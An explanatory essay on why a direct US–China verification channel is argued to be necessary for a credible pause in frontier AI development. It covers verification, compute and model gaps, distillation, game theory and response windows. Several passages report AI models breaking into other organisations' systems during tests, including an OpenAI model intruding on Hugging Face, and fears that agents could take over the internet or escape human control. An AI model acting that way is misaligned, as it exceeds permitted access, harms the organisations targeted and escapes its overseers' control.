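# Why a US–China direct verification channel is considered necessary for a credible AI pause

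## The proposal and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies can build such systems, and the leading ones work in the United States and China. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, staff at these companies have asked for the option of a pause, meaning an agreed halt to building more capable frontier systems for a set time or until set conditions are met. Many of them say that both countries would have to stop and that each would need a way to check that the other had. They argue that a pause would not be credible unless the two governments had a direct channel for checking on each other.

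The proposal is for the United States and China to pause together, though it is easily mistaken for a call on the United States to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue about that mistake. The supporter of a pause keeps proposing a bilateral agreement, transparent and enforceable by both sides, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

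The claim has four premises:

1. A pause that left out either the United States or China would be ineffective.
2. Neither government would keep to a pause on the other's word.
3. Each government can check the other's compliance well enough.
4. The checking needs a direct channel between the two governments.

The following sections test these in turn, and all of them are open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, for instance, argues that the United States could slow its own industry and probably keep its lead without any agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) holds that the arms-control method of counting weapons and capping their number does not fit a general-purpose technology.

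A channel could be necessary for a credible pause even if verification turned out to be impossible. In that case, no credible pause would be available and the channel would be useless. The premises also don't establish that either country would be willing to pause. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, agrees that American companies cannot slow down unless China does too. But he adds that Chinese policymakers seem to think runaway AI is still a long way off, and asks why they would accept a slowdown because of that risk.

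### Where the claim comes from

Calls for an AI pause have included verification from the start. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* urged all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* explained that other AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. The letter named neither the United States nor China. As for method, it asked only for regulators who would track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power.

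By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building AI systems, which gave advocates of a pause a new argument. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, disclosed that the company's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. The report argued that this trend, if it continued far enough, would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

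Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and they set out what that would require. Several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also need to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark thought this would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many other uses, and a lab that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. They cited the 1987 US–Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can verify limits on a complex technology, but noted that such regimes took decades to build and that AI leaves much less time. A single lab could pause immediately, but they thought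 this would mostly change which lab was ahead.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the proposal as arms control. The comparison is fair, except that in Favaro and Clark's account it is labs that stop and verify. They did not argue that governments have to check each other.

A month later, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. In July an OpenAI model under internal test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories wrote that each company and each country was under intense pressure not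 to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical means and institutions that would let governments and companies control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at that point, which helps explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatures therefore show wide support for having the option to slow down, but they are little evidence of support for using it. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought the effort could start with only the United States and China.

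Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, and in September he called for an actual slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with permanent places inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He had seen little sense in the 2023 proposal because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thought an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

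Amodei's third step has four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He considered a full pause unlikely, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* attributes to the extreme difficulty of verifying compliance. He argued that without an agreement, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) criticises this passage for never specifying what the lead is in.

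Amodei is blunter in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei runs a company that sells frontier models, so he has an interest in viewing a pause as undesirable. His doubt about verification does not depend on that interest, and it directly challenges the view that governments could check compliance.

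The idea of a channel between the two governments has other sources. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) also called for a US–China channel on AI security, but it put the slowdown before verification, to allow time to build safeguards against covert development. If that order could work, a channel would be necessary for sustaining a pause but perhaps not for starting one.

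### Pause, pacing and credibility

A pause stops the building of more capable systems and leaves existing ones running. Proposals differ on how it would end. The pause in the 2023 letter would last at least six months. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, as two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue prefers conditions to dates, with the US and Chinese governments agreeing in advance on a red line that would start the pause and on the control schemes they would want to see before winding it down.

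Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Some critics consider this the wrong remedy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver needs to stop. He had understood Amodei to be proposing a reduction to 50, but revised the figure to 85 after Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors.

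Pausing and pacing also pose different problems for an inspector. Checking a ban on training runs above a certain size means finding out whether such a run took place, while checking a speed limit means measuring a rate. Amodei offers as his model SALT, the US–Soviet talks that put ceilings on missile numbers. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. A pause may therefore be easier to check, although it asks far more of both countries.

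Verification is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. It requires more than detecting violations, because a government must also have grounds to believe that when it finds no violation, none occurred. The rules must also be specific enough to check. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives the example of a US–China agreement under which each side would declare in advance, and accept monitoring of, any training run above a specified amount of computation on covered chips. This agreement would give warning of large runs. A pause would instead forbid them, but would need the same kind of threshold.

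Rules like these divide a country's data centres into declared sites, which it has reported under the agreement, and undeclared sites, which it has not. Inspectors from the other party or an international body can visit a declared site, which is called an on-site inspection. To find an undeclared site, a government relies at first on its national technical means, which are satellites, signals interception and other monitoring tools it uses without the other side's help.

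A pause is credible if each side has good reason to believe that the other is complying and that it would learn of any violation in time. A government's sincere intention to comply is not enough, because its rival may have no way to confirm it.

"In time" is the hardest part of the definition to meet. A breakout is a secret or sudden resumption of prohibited development to gain a lead. The response window is the time the other country then has to notice and act before the advantage is decisive. Suppose a hidden effort would take nine months to produce a decisive lead, and the other country would need three months to restart its own programme. Its monitors then have six months to find the violation. A technique that takes a year would be too slow, however reliable, but one that misses small violations may be adequate. Members of the group behind the ten-year proposal rely on this last point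 in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They concede that a small model in training on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but say that a model significantly beyond the current frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

### Compute, training and copying

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI compute at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15. Compute matters to verification because data centres and their power supplies are large physical structures that outsiders can see.

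Outsiders cannot easily tell what a data centre's chips are being used for. Training builds or improves a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs better. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Ordinary AI chips do both, so a data centre carrying out a forbidden training run can look from outside like one answering questions about recipes, an example given by The New Indian Express. The ten-year proposal is meant to remove this ambiguity. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which restrict certain operations that training requires.

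Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and together they make up the trained model. Because they are data, anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A country could therefore keep to a pause in its own data centres and still gain a stronger model by stealing its weights.

Distillation is a less direct form of copying, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This transfers some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader, because Chinese labs also benefit from published research, efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, and espionage. What would happen if only the United States stopped would depend on how much Chinese labs rely on American ones.

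### A suspicious power surge

People use the word "channel" for several quite different arrangements between governments, and a single hard case separates them. Imagine that a pause is in force. It bans large training runs and permits inference. American analysts notice that a big data centre in China has begun to draw twice its usual power. Perhaps a popular chatbot has gained many new users. Perhaps the operators have begun a secret training run. (Chinese analysts could as easily be looking at a site in Texas.)

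The analysts' information comes from spying in the broad sense, which includes national technical means. More spying might help, since further satellite passes could show new cooling equipment and an intercepted message could settle the question. But the Chinese government has no obligation to respond to what spying turns up. American officials may also hesitate to present their evidence because it could reveal how they got it.

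A leaders' hotline would let the American president ask the Chinese leader whether China is observing the pause. A call might calm a crisis or convey how seriously Washington takes the matter, but it can produce only an assurance, and the two countries need verification because an assurance is not enough.

An incident channel lets each government warn the other about a dangerous AI event, but it gives neither the right to check anything. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026. It would work well if an AI system had escaped its developers' control and taken over the data centre's chips, because both governments would then want the warning to get through. It is poorly suited to a suspected breach of a pause, because the Americans would have no accident to report and a Chinese government that was cheating would not want to disclose anything.

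Scientists and officials in an expert dialogue could spend some months working on general questions that a verification agreement would need answered, such as which power readings distinguish training from inference, or how an operator could falsify its records. But they would have no authority over this particular building.

A verification channel is a standing arrangement through which two governments exchange declarations, arrange checks, query suspicious findings and settle disputes. In this case, the Americans would first check whether China had declared the site. If it hadn't, and the agreement required it to declare sites that large, the omission would itself be a violation. If it had, the Americans could compare the surge with the declared use and send a formal query, which China would have to answer by a deadline, for example with the data centre's usage logs. If the logs didn't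 explain the surge, the Americans could request an on-site inspection. If China refused, the dispute would go to whatever body the two governments had set up for that purpose. If that body couldn't resolve it, the United States could treat the pause as broken and resume its own work. The deadlines for all these steps would together have to fit within the response window.

An innocent operator also benefits from the procedure, because it can clear itself before a false alarm ends the pause. But War on the Rocks warns that logs and inspections that reassure a rival can also reveal strategically valuable information. Chinese inspectors would have the same access in the United States that American inspectors obtained in China.

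## Whether a pause by one country would achieve anything

The argument against pausing alone is that the other country, having promised nothing, would carry on. If the leading country stopped building more capable systems, the other would reach its level some months later. If the leader were still waiting by then, the other country would go on to build the systems that the leader thought too dangerous. The pause would have delayed those systems only a little, and they would be in the hands of people who might be less careful with them.

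A pause by China alone would do even less, because China trails the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, so a Chinese pause over that period would not have delayed any of them. The main disagreement is about whether a pause by the United States alone would achieve anything.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump answered calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* describes a more specific fear that a country with much better models could hack into its rival's banks and use the same models to block any hacking in return. The rival would then have no protection like nuclear deterrence. How soon an American pause would create that danger depends on how far behind China is now.

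### The gap in models and compute

IFP estimates that Chinese models are about 8 months behind American ones and that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute. It bases the 8 months on historical trends, but its only source for the compute ratio is forthcoming work, so outsiders cannot yet check the ratio. The American advantage in chip production is much larger, at 50 to 100 times. IFP says the compute advantage is smaller because China buys some American chips legally, smuggles others, may obtain more from foreign chip foundries through front companies, and rents the most powerful chips through cloud services.

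In another estimate, which ChinaTalk describes, IFP puts the top American labs' compute at about 16 times that of the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from distillation experiments by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

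This calculation also shows why a huge advantage in chips gives only a fairly small lead in time. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates a longer lead of one to two years for the same advantage.

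Most other estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are close to IFP's. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American labs often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei puts the gap at six to 12 months. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a joint US–UK government assessment that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is probably about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

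Sources agree less on whether the gap is closing. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But in late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said the gap could widen to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese access to rented chips and American labs defend themselves against distillation.

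Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is the outlier, concluding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). But scores don't measure how long it takes to catch up, and even a small difference can take many months to make up. The finding also looks dated, since Tom's Hardware gives the best public American model 65 points and the best Chinese model 47 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

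Eight months is therefore a reasonable working figure for the lag, but scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The argument against pausing alone depends on how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two periods are equal only if the follower keeps up the leader's past pace, and a follower that learns from the leader may not manage that once the leader stops.

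### A six-month halt, worked through

Suppose the leader is 8 months ahead and halts for six, and measure each side's position in months of progress at the normal pace.

A country that pauses alone can delay the global frontier by no more than its lead over a rival that advances independently. If a country with an eight-month lead pauses for six months, the rival makes six months of progress but remains two months behind. Nobody has passed the leader's old level, so the frontier is delayed by the full six months. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the rival catches up after eight and is four months ahead by the end. The frontier is then delayed by only eight months, and the leader has fallen behind.

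Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and half of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's latest work and ends when the leader pauses. During a six-month pause, the follower would make three months of progress, leaving the leader five months ahead. After a year-long pause, the leader would still be two months ahead.

| Length of the leader's halt | Follower advances independently | Follower loses half its speed |
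|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Leader 2 months ahead | Leader 5 months ahead |
| 8 months | Level | Leader 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | Follower 4 months ahead | Leader 2 months ahead |
| 16 months | Follower 8 months ahead | Level |

The follower's loss of half its speed is an assumption chosen for illustration. IFP's estimate that distillation wins back half of the American lead concerns how far behind Chinese labs are, and nobody has measured how fast they would move without American models to learn from. The slowdown would probably not be immediate either, because the follower could keep learning from the leader's existing models at roughly full speed until it had little left to learn from them. The leader's remaining margin after six months would then be between two and five months.

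A follower's reliance on copying would matter most once it had nearly caught up. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang reasoned that distilling Claude could at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to overtake Claude. If he is right, a follower that relied on copying would slow down at about the level where the leader had stopped.

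There is good evidence that Chinese labs copy American models on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. According to the article, American firms now spend over half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on the results without the expense. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without distillation the gap between the United States and China could almost double.

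Followers learn from a leader partly by seeing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after one runner first did. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. If the leader paused, it would no longer show followers what is possible.

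Chinese labs also do original research, however. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading the world in research on making models more efficient, and Hindustan Times notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. In an earlier analysis, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. China might also speed up if Beijing responded to an American halt by pooling its chips in one project.

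American policy is also changing how much Chinese labs depend on American ones. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese labs will fall further behind, but any progress they make will come from their own work. An American halt would then begin with a larger American lead but do less to slow Chinese labs.

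### The case for stopping first

The most modest argument for acting alone is that a country with a lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. ChinaTalk examines two ways of doing so. If the government limited American labs' compute or their use of AI to automate research, the labs would lose a good part of their lead but probably not all of it. At three months per doubling of compute, halving their compute would set them back only about three months. If American labs instead waited longer to release finished models, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the true gap might even widen. Any such widening would depend on labs continuing to improve their models in private, which they would not do during a pause.

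Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about safety rules, calling their effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That is a good reason to reject the claim that any safety measure would let China win. But the argument is about safety work, which slows AI development far less than a halt of many months would.

A pause limited to the length of the lead may also be too short. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, which is longer than his own estimate of the gap except at the very top of its range. IFP thinks stricter controls on chips and distillation could, at best, extend the lead to over two years. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that policymakers would ever consider the lead long enough. None of the people she asked in Washington had a clear answer about how far ahead the United States needed to be. She argues that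 the worry is mostly psychological, since people keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear, such as abundant electricity, even though electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips China lacks. If she is right, a plan to extend the lead before slowing down could postpone the slowdown forever.

Other advocates want the United States to stop first to get China to negotiate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) says the AI Futures Project thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to "buy time and signal seriousness to China". The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The AI Futures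 Project thinks the US government could require American companies to slow down today with almost no preparation.

Lifland proposes a unilateral pause but does not claim that one country pausing would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary. The unilateral pause is a first step, and its value depends on how Beijing responds.

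Some evidence suggests that restraint could spread. Racing spreads, at least among companies. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to pursue it too. It is less clear that stopping would spread in the same way. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responded to Anthropic's June report by noting that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. A halt that Washington imposed on every American lab would be harder to dismiss as a commercial manoeuvre.

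Noahpinion argues that even people who want an agreement should protect the American lead, because it expects the Chinese government to cooperate on safety only if the United States is comfortably ahead. Under Lifland's plan, by contrast, the lead would shrink during the talks. If China advanced independently, American negotiators would have about 8 months before the lead was gone, and Beijing might prefer to wait. Neither side can cite a precedent from AI, so the disagreement rests mostly on judgements about the Chinese leadership.

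A final argument for stopping alone is that the most urgent danger may come from American systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents disclosed between July and September 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems, several during tests. Amodei feared in September that within six to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet. An American halt would delay such an accident at an American lab whatever China did, and even a few months could matter if engineers used them well.

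But the same danger would arise in China once its models became as capable. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* advises anyone worried about the most powerful American AI to expect the same from China about six months later. The list of incidents doesn't show which country is more careful, because American companies disclosed these cases, Google only after a newspaper asked, and Chinese labs may have had others that nobody reported. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of releasing near-frontier models without safeguards against misuse, but it competes with them.

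### One company's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

Anthropic's delay of one stage of one model's training is weak evidence that a pause by a whole country would be useless. The company continued its other research, and its American rivals, which are often only a few months behind or ahead, continued everything. A national pause would stop all of these companies at once, including their research, and leave only foreign developers to catch up.

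The same model gives much larger effects for a broader rule. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better AI model to build more capable successors. Lifland's group projects that if the law began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the group calls its assumptions about the rule generous. The projections still suggest that how broadly a measure applies matters more than how many weeks a single company waits.

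### Whether two countries are enough

A pause that has to last longer than the American lead needs both the United States and China. This includes the ten-year proposal and probably the year or two that Amodei wants. A pause of a few months does not necessarily need both. Showing that the two countries would be enough without any others requires separate evidence, because other countries make the chips, host data centres and can download the models.

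Chip-making comes first because it limits what everyone else can do. MeriTalk's report on Stanford's AI Index notes that the world's supply chains depend on chip manufacturing concentrated in Taiwan. IFP's recommendations for controlling chips rely on allied countries' equipment and on foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. A bill IFP supports would have Washington negotiate the remaining restrictions with allied governments or impose them alone. During a pause, these suppliers could keep a third country from building a frontier programme if they cooperated, or equip one if they sold freely.

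About 10 percent of existing compute is also outside both countries, based on the shares given earlier of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. That is two-thirds of what China has. No single government controls this remainder, which makes it less of a threat than its size suggests. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* counts nearly 5,500 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. But foreign developers can rent compute in those other countries. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand, and IFP concludes that a verification arrangement must account for the compute that American and Chinese developers use in third countries. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region had spare capacity after Washington tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers. This shows that American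 rules affect data centres abroad, and also that idle chips would be available to a new customer.

Freely downloadable models are harder to control. Most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, and no agreement can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A pause does not require recalling them, but they give newcomers a strong starting point, and newcomers can also distil them by training new models on their outputs. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from the result. Developers anywhere can do the same if the weights are open.

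Newcomers also need less and less compute. IFP reports that the efficiency of pretraining may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two. A pause would probably slow this improvement, because the paused labs do much of the research behind it, but academics and companies in other countries could continue. The United States and China could therefore hold back the frontier alone for perhaps a year or two, provided chip-makers did not supply a competitor. A longer pause would need other governments to enforce it on their own territory. Kumari asks whether the rest of the world will have a say if the two powers set the pace. Countries that had no part in writing the limits would have less reason to enforce them.

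## Why a promise alone would not hold

A pause that outlasts the American lead in AI needs both countries to take part. The simplest way to get one would be for the two presidents to announce it and take each other at their word. Whether that could work depends on how each government would respond if it believed the other's promise, since it might stop too or might see a chance to get ahead.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard game for each possibility.

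### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose each government either pauses or secretly keeps building, and that each outcome gives each government a score from 0 to 10. In the tables below, the American score comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does best if it builds while the other pauses:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
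| United States builds | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China pauses, the United States scores 6 by pausing and 10 by building. If China builds, the United States scores 0 by pausing and 2 by building. Building is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both build and score 2 instead of the 6 each would get if both paused. A promise does not change these scores. Believing the other side's promise makes cheating more attractive, because building gains 4 points against a rival that pauses and 2 against a rival that builds.

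The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Building alone now scores 5, which is less than a joint pause:

| | China pauses | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| United States builds | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A government now wants to pause if it is sure the other will. If it expects the other to build, it should build too, since a payoff of 2 is better than 0. Both pausing and both building are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

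Even here, a promise helps less than it seems to. A government that intends to build still gains if its rival pauses, scoring 5 instead of 2. It would therefore make the same promise as an honest government, and the rival could not tell the two apart.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government wants to cheat, so verification has to make cheating not worth the risk. In the stag hunt, a government would rather not cheat but fears that its rival will, so verification has to reassure it that the rival is pausing. With the stag hunt scores above, a government that thinks its rival will pause with probability q expects 6q from pausing and 5q + 2(1 − q) from building, so it should pause only if q is at least two-thirds.

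The confidence each country needs in the other's restraint can be much lower. Katzke and Futerman (2025) think a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they score mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. If a lone racer gets 2 and the country it leaves behind gets 0, restraint is the better choice once the chance that the rival will cooperate exceeds one in nine. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not match the game their text describes.) They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

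### Which game the two governments are in

Analysts have described the situation as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the first model to countries as well as companies. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the same model and finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), prefer the stag hunt, although the reward for cooperating in their version is partly trade and avoided mistakes rather than a pause. These are choices of model, and testing them requires asking what the governments themselves value.

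American officials mostly talk as though a lead were valuable in itself, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt. In September 2026 Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to other "hoaxes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that a country in the lead does not open its work to its rival. His tone was softer after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, when he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the regulations destroyed trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking about the same summit, said that the United States "must stay ahead".

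Chinese statements put more weight on the shared danger. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A few days earlier, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A government that fully believed this would hardly want to build such systems in secret.

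The same essay blames unilateral export controls for falling trust between the great powers. The editorial *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, in the state-run Global Times, accuses people in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext for tighter chip controls. Officials who hold that view would probably distrust an American offer to pause. Kyle Chan's impression is that Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is a long way off, which suggests that the fear expressed in *Qiushi* does not yet drive policy.

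This evidence suggests that the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't settle which game China is in. Calls for cooperation are weak evidence, because a government prefers a joint pause to a joint race in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Nor does the current race settle the question, since a government in a stag hunt also builds if it expects its rival to. The games differ in whether a government would still build if it knew that the other had stopped and that nobody could catch it cheating, and no government is likely to answer that in public.

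An agreement should therefore assume the prisoner's dilemma. Checks strong enough to deter a government tempted to cheat will also reassure one that fears the other side will cheat, but checks meant only to reassure may not deter cheating.

### How likely detection has to be

Take a government that expects its rival to comply. Complying pays C. Cheating pays B if the rival does not detect it, and R if the rival does, because the rival then resumes its own programme and the race is on again. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays pR + (1 − p)B on average. Complying is at least as good when

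C ≥ pR + (1 − p)B, or p ≥ (B − C)/(B − R).

The prisoner's dilemma above has B = 10, C = 6 and R = 2, so the chance of detection must be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 50 percent.

With only a promise in place, the chance of detecting a violation (p) depends on what satellites and spies can already find. If they put p above the threshold, the promise would hold without further checks. The second premise, that a promise is not enough, therefore means that satellites and spies alone leave p too low. Whether they do depends on how well a country could hide a programme.

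The threshold also rises with the value of a secret lead. If the lead were worth 20 instead of 10, detection would have to be 78 percent likely. If detection led only to a diplomatic protest and the cheater could carry on, R might be higher than C, and then even certain detection would not deter cheating. Verification can also lower B because, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, it makes a large lead harder for a defector to build.

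Detection has to come within the response window. If the other country learns of a breakout too late to act, the cheater still gets B. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a secret project eventually but only a 40 percent chance of finding it in time. That inspection system would fail in the example above, because only the 40 percent chance counts.

### Why the response window shrinks

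In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how long the window would be and how it would change during a pause. The model is meant to test any such agreement, including Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario with a five-year pause.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. It covers the period from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would need 18 months for this. The follower advances in two ways:

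follower's speed = own research + δ × (gap to the leader)

The second term is diffusion, which is everything the follower picks up from the leader's work. In Gan's calibration, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. After the leader halts, diffusion shrinks along with the gap, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the follower's original lag. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the monthly diffusion rate and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

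The 81 percent is Gan's estimate, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped.

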